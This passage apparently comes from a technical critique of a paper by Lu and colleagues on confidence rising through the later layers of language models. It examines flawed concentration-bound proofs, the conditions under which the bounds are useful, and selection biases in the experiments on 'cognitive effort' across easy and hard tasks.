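exp(−ng²/(2b²)).

Here g is a lower limit on the expected increase, and b is an upper limit on how far an increase can be from its mean. A second theorem gives the same bound for the effect of adding one more layer to the probe.

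Lu and colleagues derive g from three other assumptions about the later layers: each update tends to raise the margin, updates have limited size, and the slope of the margin does not change too sharply. They set g = μ − κR²/2, where μ is the assumed minimum benefit from the direction of the update, R is the maximum update size, and κ limits how fast the slope changes. The theorem applies only when g is positive.

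The first proof correctly defines the differences X_t − m_t but then adds back the overall means E[X_t] instead of the conditional means m_t. The second proof applies the inequality to X_1 + … + X_n − E[X_1 + … + X_n], which is invalid for the same reason McDiarmid's formula failed for the all-or-nothing scores. If the increases are all 1 or all 3 with equal probability, they satisfy the assumptions with g = 1 and b = 1, but the total is far below its expected value half the time.

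Both theorems still hold because they need only a one-sided bound. The total is at least ng + M_n, so it can be zero or negative only if M_n ≤ −ng. However, the history must end before the model draws token t. Once that token is fixed, the layers produce a fixed result, so a lower limit on the conditional mean would require every increase to be at least g.

The paper assumes the limit b and states it in two different ways. In words, b limits how far the increase can be from its mean. This confines the increase to an interval of length 2b, and the range form gives exactly the stated bound. The formula instead limits the margin at each layer. The difference between two such margins can span an interval of length 4b, which reduces the exponent to a quarter of its stated size.

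The ratio of g to b determines whether the theorem is useful. For 1,000 tokens and g = 0.1, the stated bound is 0.7% if b = 1 but 82% if b = 5. The experiments test whether confidence rises but do not estimate g or b.

They covered eight models and eight datasets, paired into easy and hard tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge. Confidence rose through the later layers and was higher with a deeper probe. But the method finds where these later layers begin by scanning backwards from the last layer until the rise stops, so the rise is partly a result of this selection.

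The researchers also summed the gap between confidence and 1 over the later layers and called the total cognitive effort. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, cognitive effort was 1.78 on easy coding tasks and 3.05 on hard ones, and hard tasks had the larger value in nearly all comparisons. The largest difference between easy and hard tasks was 1.1 with the standard probe and 2.0 with the deeper one. But the researchers chose the probe depth for each model to maximise this difference, which favours the deeper probe in the comparison.
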